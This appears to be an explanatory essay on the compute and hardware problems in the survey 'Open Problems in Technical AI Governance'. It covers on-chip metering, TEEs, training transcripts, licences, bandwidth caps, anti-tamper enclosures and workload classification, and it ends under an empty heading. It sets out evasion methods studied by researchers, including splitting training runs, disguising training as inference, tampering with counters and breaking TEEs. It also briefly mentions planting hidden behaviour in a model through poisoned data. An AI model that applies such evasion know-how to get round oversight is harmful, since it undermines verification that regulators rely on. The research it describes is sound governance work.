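# The Hardware and Compute Problems in "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance"

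## What the survey asks about hardware, and who has used it

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* surveys unsolved technical problems that hinder efforts to govern artificial intelligence, whether by law, treaty or companies' own rules. Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford led the work. They posted it in July 2024, and a revised version with 33 authors appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. The part on computing hardware covers how a regulator could find out where AI chips are, what they are computing and whether anyone has tampered with them, and how far the chips themselves could enforce a limit.

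The survey defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Bucknall (2024), in a talk also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, said the group had chosen this definition from several available. For example, if a law requires developers to report every large training run, someone has to work out how to count the computation in a run and how an inspector could check the count. The survey collects problems of this kind for researchers to work on and funders to support.

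"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" arranges its problems on a grid of targets and capacities. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The capacities are things a regulator or an outside party needs to be able to do, such as assess a system, gain access to it, verify claims about it and keep it secure. Two more capacities, turning policy goals into workable requirements and monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, apply across all the targets. The taxonomy is based on literature searches and discussions with experts. That is a reasonable way to begin surveying a field, but it doesn't rank the problems, and a question's inclusion among the 101 numbered ones shows only that knowledgeable people considered it open. Of the many listed authors, only Reuel and Bucknall endorse the whole text, so a passage about chips may not reflect the views of another author, such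 as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

### Why regulators look at compute

Compute means the chips and computing work used to train and run AI systems. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

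The EU and the United States have both written compute thresholds into rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters with links faster than 100 Gbit/s and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

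*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can block chip exports, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, because one can count operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the supply chain helps, because a few firms dominate it, including Nvidia in chip design and TSMC in manufacturing. It also reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules aimed at those chips could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

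Counting compute is the weakest part of this case. A FLOP total is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. A more basic problem is verification. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. Most of the survey's hardware questions relate to this lack of independent checks.

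### The eight areas

Many proposed solutions rest on two ideas from computer security. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner and can sign statements about what it ran. In remote attestation, a device uses a signed statement to prove its identity and state to someone elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the two could be combined to count compute. The chip first generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside a security module on the chip, and the regulator receives the public key before any measurement starts. A meter then records some indicator of activity, such as clock cycles, ideally inside a TEE where the owner cannot alter the figures. The security module signs the record with the private key, and the regulator uses the public key to confirm that the record came from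 that chip.

A valid signature does not guarantee an accurate count. If somebody has opened the package and altered the meter, the chip will sign false figures, and the regulator learns nothing about chips that sent no report. An owner could also split a job among several data centres so that each part looks small. An accurate count therefore depends on protecting the meter and on the regulator knowing which chips exist and where they are. This is why the survey's 23 compute questions, a little under a quarter of its total, cover so many areas.

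| Capacity and question numbers | Area | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment, 13–17 | Chip and cluster specifications | Defining which chips and clusters a rule should cover |
| Assessment, 13–17 | Workload classification | Telling AI training from other jobs without reading the customer's code or data |
| Access, 34–36 | Unequal access to compute | Getting enough compute to researchers outside the large companies |
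| Verification, 49–54 | Chip location | Checking where a chip is after its sale or export |
| Verification, 49–54 | Workload verification | Checking a developer's claims about a particular job |
| Security, 72–80 | Hardware security mechanisms | Using features such as TEEs to protect AI systems |
| Security, 72–80 | Anti-tamper hardware | Making physical interference difficult, or at least visible |
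| Security, 72–80 | Usage restrictions | Making hardware enforce limits on its own use |

A bad specification can defeat the rule it serves. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. A rule based only on the power of a single chip would miss these customers, while one broad enough to catch them might also cover many people who only play games.

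Classification and verification are easy to confuse because both concern what a chip is doing. A workload is a job run on a set of chips, such as a training run or a climate simulation. Classification means inferring the kind of job from outside signals, such as power draw or network traffic, perhaps without help from whoever is running it. Verification means testing a developer's claim about a workload, such as that a run used a certain amount of compute or left out a certain dataset, without exposing the model or the data. The signals that are easier to collect are not enough for verification and may not be enough for classification, since, as Ansari notes, power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model.

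Unlike the other areas, which mostly concern tracking or limiting chips, unequal access to compute concerns getting chips to people. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more, some with over 100,000 H100s. University groups have nothing comparable, so they struggle to reproduce or challenge what the companies report. Most of the gap is due to money, and engineering can help mainly by making shared facilities run better. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of one such facility, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Access also differs between countries. In a 2024 study of public cloud data centres, Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins sorted countries into those that host chips suited to training, those whose chips suit only the running of finished models,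 and those with neither. Governments in the last group have little hardware to inspect or switch off. But concentration can also make regulation easier, and O'Gara and colleagues want oversight to fall on the few large developers and to spare startups and academics. Widening access to compute conflicts with keeping oversight that narrow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposes an international agreement to restrict AI training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of its recent papers, includes the spread of AI hardware among the developments that could make later restrictions unworkable. Public facilities that keep good records would add less to this problem than spreading chips among many owners.

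### What the authors claim for these tools

Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should build the tools, and they do not claim that the tools are feasible. They present technical work as one component of governance, supporting political decisions that no tool can make. They also warn about surveillance, since a mechanism that lets a government see what a data centre is computing could let it see much else. The survey's accompanying policy brief for officials calls such uses of hardware "largely unproven".

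Two years later that judgement still held for much of the agenda. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari judged cloud companies' billing records already usable and identity checks on their customers nearly so, and these are enough for some domestic rules. The mechanisms that a treaty between rival states would need most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a training run went, were among the least mature. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

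Other researchers have doubts about the scope of agendas like this one. In a workshop proposal, Winecoff, Tseng and colleagues observe that technical AI governance aims to govern components such as data, models and compute, while recent calls for a sociotechnical approach stress the social infrastructure around them. Reuel and colleagues had already conceded the general point. The criticism still applies to hardware, because the eight areas include no question about who would run a register of chips or what should happen to a company that fails an inspection.

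### Earlier sources and later users

Many of the hardware ideas are older than the survey, which cites the works they came from. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that an inspector could later check how the run had gone. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested using remote attestation from a secure module on the chip to report on training. Lennart Heim and colleagues, also in 2024, examined what cloud companies could learn about their customers' workloads from data they already collect. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND introduced the "fixed set" the same year, a group of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything outside. Aarne, Fist and Heim are among the survey's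 33 authors, so its hardware questions partly continue their earlier work.

There is much better evidence that the term "technical AI governance" has spread than that the survey's hardware questions have been used. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences, hosted a *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* on 19 July 2025. Four of its eight organisers, Reuel, Bucknall, Lisa Soder and Robert Trager, had co-written the survey, so they were in large part spreading their own term. Soder also worked with Kevin Wei to organise ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, held in Seoul in 2026. Its abstract defines the field in almost the same words as the survey, but its examples are evaluations, safeguards and access controls, and don't include hardware.

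People with other interests also use the term "technical AI governance". The *Call for Papers* of a workshop on private AI governance treats it as an established field, next to AI regulation and AI safety. The European think tank interface published a summary for policy readers, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which directs them to an online repository of the research questions.

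Some events that used the term "technical AI governance" did cover hardware. The nonprofit FAR.AI held a conference in Washington, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025), to build networks in the field. Its programme included hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that report on or limit the chip's use. But CNAS and RAND were partners in the event, and both had published on the subject before the survey appeared. At a Technical AI Governance Hackathon in Berkeley, held from 30 January to 1 February 2026, participants were invited to build verification systems. The organisers wrote on Meetup that international verification mechanisms "exist and work" and lack only practical tools at scale. This claim is much more confident than the survey, and Ansari's ratings two months later give it little support.

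The 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues shows the clearest use of the survey's hardware questions. It grew out of a workshop in August 2024, a month after the survey came out, and refers readers to the survey and two other works for a fuller discussion of other options. Four of its topics overlap closely with the survey's areas: workloads, chip location, licences for use and physical tampering. But it credits particular ideas to Shavit, Aarne, Heim and Kulp rather than to the survey. O'Gara and colleagues then presented the report as a spotlight talk at the first ICML workshop, so the survey's authors had at least given this line of work a platform.

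The second workshop included six papers from MIRI's technical governance team. Three propose specific methods for checking how chips are used, which falls under workload classification and workload verification, and one of these won the best paper award. MIRI's overview presents them as groundwork for agreements between states that do not trust each other and does not mention the survey. Ansari's 2026 review is perhaps the strongest evidence that one could write broadly about hardware governance without the survey, since its 49 references include all four of the earlier works but omit it. The survey probably helped newcomers find these problems and gave researchers a common name to meet under. There is much less evidence that it changed what hardware specialists worked on.

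Influence on policy is harder still to establish. The brief made four recommendations:

- funders should support technical governance research through open calls;
- policymakers should work with technical experts to set feasible objectives;
- government AI safety institutes should do such research themselves, beyond testing models;
- summits and international bodies should give the field more attention.

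The brief was written mainly for governments, but researchers and nonprofits organised the events described here, so the events are weak evidence that anyone took its advice. These papers and programmes also don't document a link between the survey and any law, and a shared subject would not be enough to show one. The Chip Security Act, a US proposal on locating exported chips, falls within one of the eight areas, but Asher Brass and Aarne had written about location checks for AI chips in 2024, and lawmakers worried about smuggling had their own reasons to be interested.

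## Design studies: counting computation and enforcing limits

Suppose a developer reports training a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at most, and the developer says the run achieved 40% of that speed:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US order. The EU threshold was still in force when Ansari reviewed the rules in April 2026. The AI Act allows updates to that threshold but has no automatic formula for them. Some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶, which would put this run below it.

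A verifier who doubts the total has to check each factor. The number of chips is probably the hardest to check, because some chips may send no report. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which devices a cluster contains before treating its measurements as complete. Peak speed depends on the chip model and the number format. An H100, for example, is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The 40% utilization figure usually comes from the developer's own monitoring. Checking the 100 days requires a clock that the owner can't alter and a rule for when a run begins and ends.

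A verifier who trusts everything except the 40% can still assume the chips ran at full speed and calculate a ceiling of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier can then show that the run stayed below a 10²⁶ threshold, but not that it passed 10²⁵, because the total would be under 10²⁵ if the chips had averaged less than about 12% of peak speed.

A rule based on a compute threshold can miss models it was meant to cover, even when computation is counted correctly. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have disguised its training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold.

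### Two ways to check the count

One way uses a TEE. In the version Reuel and colleagues describe, the TEE runs a given program on given inputs and returns the output with a signature confirming that the computation ran as intended. The chip could also return a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters it. The developer can keep the data private and later prove a connection to the run by reproducing the hash.

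*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab applies this idea to training. Keys held in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

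Such a record would allow a second estimate of the compute, one that doesn't require knowing the chips' speed or utilisation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per model parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. If a signed record showed that a 400-billion-parameter model was trained on 14.4 trillion tokens, the estimate would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

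Reuel and colleagues note that the firmware for this doesn't exist on current hardware and might have to be unusually secure, and that the overhead could be prohibitive for the largest runs. Laboratory measurements are better evidence on security and overhead than any design study. Even if both problems were solved, a TEE would make a record hard to falsify but wouldn't stop the developer from running other software outside it.

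The other way needs no TEE. Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on a training transcript, a record of the run that others can check later. It would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, firmware on the chips periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the data and settings used between snapshots.
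3. Inspectors collect logs from a sample of chips and check that the hashes fit the transcript.
4. A neutral cluster, which both sides trust, starts from one snapshot, repeats the training described in the transcript and compares the result with the next snapshot.

Repeating the whole training run would double the computation, so the cluster would repeat only a sample. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For the run above, that would take 600 chips for 100 days. But if the developer falsified only one segment, the chance of finding it falls to 6%. Missing one segment matters because a small amount of harmful data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

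Computers round off when they add fractions, so random changes in the order of addition can slightly change the result. An honest second run may therefore not reproduce the snapshot exactly. The verifier has to allow some difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Researchers have since tested how closely a second run can match the first. Forgery is another concern. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" reports that later work found ways to use little computation to fake proof-of-learning, a related method for showing that somebody trained a model.

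Both sides would also have to trust the cluster, which would handle the developer's weights and data, but each would have reason to suspect hardware supplied by the other. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a more recent working draft, proposes a design that does not rely on one machine trusted by both sides. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The developer keeps this traffic, and the verifier receives only hashes of it. When the verifier picks some hashes at random, the developer has to load the matching data into a sealed-off facility inside the data centre. Three separate computers there repeat the work, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the facility until their answers agree.

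The design needs no new AI chips and could use mostly ordinary components, a major advantage over changing the chips. However, it depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps, and it suits running finished models better than training, which moves far more data between servers. The draft treats a FLOP total alone as too little information for a serious agreement, since the total doesn't show what a model is for. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, although a system that can examine individual workloads also has to protect much more sensitive information.

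### Three ways to build a meter into a chip

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right.

A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the body that authorises use. That body signs a licence for the number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry and raises its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence can't be reused because it was signed for a different number.

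Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and repeat this on every chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and attackers who infer secrets from power use. Even a budget several times larger would take up only a few per cent of the chip, so area is probably not the main obstacle.

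The second design puts the checks in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview by Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors, describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything the chip connects to. A sealed enclosure protects both. The processor can check the instructions and data going in and out against a rule and sign a statement that the chip complied. Its owner could update the rules with the approval of the agreed parties, which would be harder if the rules were built into circuits at the factory.

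The third design adapts the H100's existing counters, which track operations, memory use and data transfer. It is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

| Design | What an attacker has to defeat | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Many security blocks | Most of the blocks on every chip | Fitting them into a commercial chip without blocking legitimate work |
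| One guarantee processor | One enclosure or one processor per device | Inspecting all traffic without slowing the chip |
| Existing counters | The firmware that reads them | Making the readings trustworthy |

Ansari suggests using counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That division seems sensible, but it relies on guarantee processors for the harder case, and nobody has yet shown one working at full speed.

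### Licences and limits on bandwidth

A meter can enforce a limit if the chip slows down or stops at a set reading. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), describes a firmware version that could be ready sooner than security blocks. The chip counts clock cycles and needs a new licence when it has used up its allowance. To prevent cheating, each licence carries a signature, a serial number and the identity of one chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, but its customers have much less to gain from breaking the lock than a government shut out of AI training would.

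*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends licensing to a treaty. A national regulator or an international body would set FLOP quotas and could pause AI development by declining to renew licences. But a quota on each chip doesn't by itself limit a training run. If 10,000 chips each have a licence for 10²¹ FLOP, their owner can combine them for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. To limit training runs, the authority would have to add up licences by owner or control which chips work together.

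Limits on bandwidth are meant to do the latter. In large training runs, chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Ansari reports one version of the "fixed set" that would limit bandwidth to anything outside the approved group, or pod, to less than 1 GB/s. For a 400-billion-parameter model, one full set of updates in 16-bit numbers is 800 GB. Sending it would take over 13 minutes at 1 GB/s, compared with 16 seconds at 50 GB/s, a common speed for links between AI servers. A run that exchanged updates at every step would become impractical.

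O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator could raise or lower the permitted number. Broken chips would be easier to replace than in a fixed pod. Encrypting the links could enforce the cap, because a chip without the right key couldn't read the traffic.

In both versions, an attacker may need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then pass combined updates between pods that are supposed to be separate, whereas with licences the attacker has to unlock every chip. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make bandwidth limits even less effective, with or without tampering.

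### Sealing the hardware

All these mechanisms depend on the owner being unable to open the device and change it. Manufacturers have sealed small security processors for decades, often with a fine conducting mesh that detects drilling or cutting. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. They knew of no publicly known break of these products, but could not say how well the products would resist an attack by a state.

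AI chips are much harder to enclose. They draw hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the same barrier that keeps tools out. Fast data links must also cross it, and each opening for a cable or coolant pipe is a possible way in. Enclosing a whole server or rack reduces the number of links that cross the barrier, but technicians then have to break the seal to replace a failed part.

Anti-tamper measures can leave evidence for an inspector or respond automatically, for example by erasing secret keys, blowing fuses or igniting a thin reactive layer that destroys the chip. Such responses make false alarms expensive. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have nearly three a day. Active sensors also need power during shipping and outages. Some designs avoid this need for power by deriving a key from the physical properties of the enclosure,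 so that damage destroys the key. However, reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

Ansari argues for making tampering detectable rather than promising that it is impossible, and divides attackers into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. For the first two, protection has to make cheating cost more than compliance. States can take chips apart in specialised laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips is slow and expensive, and inspectors could find the traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on similar reasoning when it inspects nuclear sites.

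This argument works well when cheating requires altering many chips and the owner wants to hide it. If 5% of the chips in a cluster show signs of tampering, inspecting 60 at random will probably reveal it. The argument is much weaker for bandwidth limits, because a handful of altered chips among 10,000 could be enough to evade the limit, and a sample would usually miss them. It also fails against a government that no longer cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne accept that tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying past use, but they want an automatic response for any promise about future use. Neither tamper evidence nor an automatic response addresses a flaw inserted at the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run.

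### How close the designs are to use

Ansari adapted the four-step feasibility scale from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from a basic idea (1) to a proven system (9). "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9, "near-term" 4 to 6, "requires R&D" 2 to 3 and "speculative" 1. Ansari chose the lower rating where sources disagreed.

On-chip meters, off-switches, guarantee processors, training transcripts and TEE reports strong enough for regulators are all rated "requires R&D". Bandwidth limits built into chips are rated "speculative", while limits on cluster size through external equipment are rated "near-term". The ratings are useful for seeing which ideas have prototypes, but they give little help in choosing between two ideas with the same rating.

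Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the chips would then take another 4 years to spread. On that timeline, work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on an integrated guarantee processor. They want large-scale deployment by 2027, which is too soon for the integrated version by their own estimate. They are therefore interested in devices that data centres could add to existing hardware, such as a replacement network card.

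Some people have begun building parts of these systems. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures a chip's power use. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying network taps and has run early experiments on proving that a machine's memory has been wiped. IFP, a US think tank, has called for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to bring a guarantee processor to readiness level 5 or 6, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic setting. The proposal comes from advocates of the technology, and its budget covers a demonstration but leaves production to industry.

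As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no fabricated version of the security blocks or the full guarantee processor, and of no physical attack tests on either. Petrie's figure of 0.5% is a sum of transistor counts from published circuits. It can't show how often faulty blocks would interrupt legitimate work, or what it would cost a skilled team to defeat them. A list of attacks and countermeasures is similarly limited, because it includes only the attacks its author thought of. Answering these questions requires manufacturing a chip and paying people to try to break it.

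### Surveillance and control

Worries about surveillance through hardware have a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and technical weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from this that monitoring should cover only the highest-risk hardware and disclose as little as possible.

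Reuel and colleagues reply that careful design can limit a regulator's powers, "for example by only requiring data flows for voluntary verification". A developer could then choose to send a signed report without giving anyone the ability to monitor or switch off the chip remotely. This reply works fairly well for TEE reports and training transcripts, where the developer holds the evidence. But a government could make the "voluntary" report a condition of buying chips or selling a model, which might leave smaller companies little choice.

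The reply doesn't cover licences and off-switches, which are designed to give someone else control. A security block stops unless the authorising body keeps approving its use, so that body can disable a chip in another country by withholding a licence. Ansari calls remote disablement politically "speculative" because countries that import chips would resist giving a few producers such power. The signing keys are also a risk. Anyone who stole them could license any number of chips, and if every copy were destroyed, all the chips that depend on them would eventually stop working. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. A related idea is to require several governments to approve a training run. Ansari found no prototype of this and no settled answer to what should happen when one government fails to respond.

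## Laboratory tests: identifying workloads, securing chips and training across sites

Papers on compute governance often cite a figure of 95% accuracy for workload classification across ten model architectures. The figure measures how accurately a classifier identified which kind of neural network was running, though Ansari describes it as accuracy in "identifying AI training". It comes from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They used records from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had labelled and released in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. All 3,430 labelled jobs were deep learning jobs on Nvidia V100 chips, so the classifier never had to distinguish AI from other workloads, such as climate simulations. The research team ran the jobs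 itself and did not disguise them.

Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) correctly described the result as telling AI workloads apart. Ansari cites that paper, so the meaning probably changed when the result was restated. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high, because Weiss and colleagues divided their data by chip, so recordings from one job on several chips could end up in both the training data and the test data.

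### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be distinguished from other workloads, as a regulator would need to do. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference (running finished models), and the other 185 included physics simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Once a second, they read nine of the chip's built-in counters, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which don't reveal code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and no run had recordings in both the data used to build the classifier and the data used to test it.

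When training runs are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training runs, with a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It flags 95 training runs, but also 495 of the 9,900 other jobs. Only 95 of the 590 flagged jobs, about 16%, are training runs.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does better, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Among the same 10,000 jobs, it would flag about 99 training runs and 303 others, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. In their own data, 97% were correct, largely because more than half of their runs were training. For 90% of the flags to be correct in the cloud company's case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

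A regulator could avoid much of this problem by checking only jobs that use thousands of chips. If half of those jobs were training, about 97% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Screening every job at a cloud company is much harder to justify, since each false alarm could lead to an inspection of an innocent customer's work.

### When the operator disguises the job

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test two months later. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Some disguises slowed the chip or used less memory. Others mixed training with inference or imitated cryptocurrency mining.

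The original classifier, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed nearly all the training jobs under some disguises. After retraining, it recognised every disguise included in the retraining. A more useful test measured its accuracy on a family of disguises left out of the retraining. Average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, against which accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

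Workload classification is also vulnerable to tampering, because all these results assume that the counters give true readings. A cloud customer usually can't alter the readings, but the owner of the hardware could replace them with a recording of a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their method needs protected counters, signed readings and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

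A sensor outside the chip doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI job. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short, deep dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

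Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. A classifier trained on three of the four disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, unless the fourth was diluted LoRA, which it caught 48–88% of the time. LoRA adapts a finished model by training a small set of added parameters, and the diluted version hides brief LoRA updates among long stretches of inference. An extra rule that looks for the power dip raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that the method would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

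LoRA is also a limited way to cheat, because it is a poor substitute for training a frontier model from scratch. It can still change what an existing model does, which matters if a rule covers modified models.

The five-second recordings may be too short for larger models. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. In a separate test on eight B200s, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took about 14 seconds. If the weights change once per step, a random five-second recording would include the update only about a third of the time. Longer recordings would solve this fairly easily. Getting access is harder because someone has to install a probe on the monitored hardware and probably keep watch over it.

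### What protected chips cost, and whether they hold

Reuel and colleagues worried that TEEs would slow the largest training runs too much. Slowdowns measured since then vary greatly, mainly because the tests covered different workloads and one of them emulated the protection.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential computing slowed inference modestly on Nvidia's H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger slowdown when a single H100 repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested both inference and training on a server with eight B200s, comparing results with the protection on and off. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in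 Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training before Nvidia had released the software for protecting several chips together, so they wrote their own encryption routines to imitate it.

| Study | Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Inference on H100s | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Inference with model swapping, one H100 | Throughput 45–70% higher without protection |
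| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s | About 1–3% with well-configured software, 30–40% with standard settings |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, 16-bit | 10–13% |
| Lee and colleagues | Training on four chips, emulated protection | 8.7 times as long on average |

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the slowdown from protection came from encrypting data and commands as they moved between components, while the calculations themselves barely slowed. Loading data onto a chip was about 15 times slower with protection on, which helps explain why swapping models slowed so much. Protection slows training more than ordinary inference because chips constantly exchange updates during training.

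Lee and colleagues give a formula for these exchanges. If *n* chips combine their updates by passing them around a ring, and do so *k* times in each training step, the number of encryption and decryption operations on each chip is:

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

Their worst case, the language model GPT-2-XL, had 142 exchanges per step. On four chips that meant 1,704 operations, and each step took almost 42 times as long as without protection. Sending fewer, larger batches of updates reduced this to about three times as long. The B200 results are better evidence for current hardware because they come from Nvidia's actual protection, but they don't establish how much it would slow frontier training. A run on 10,000 chips would need 1,250 eight-chip servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. They note that protection blocks direct transfers between a chip's memory and the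 network, which forces the data through a slower route. Nvidia says that protection on its Vera Rubin platform extends across a rack of 72 chips. This would reduce the problem within the rack, but its product page gives no measurements.

Security is the more serious weakness. In 2025, independent researchers defeated TEE protections, including Nvidia's, using physical access to the server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025) and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A company renting protected chips may trust the cloud provider not to attempt this, but a regulator checking a developer's own data centre can't assume the same of the developer, who has both kinds of access. The regulator would need a sealed enclosure or regular inspections to back up a TEE report. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection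 was secure, so their low overhead figures don't make the reports more trustworthy.

### Matching a second run

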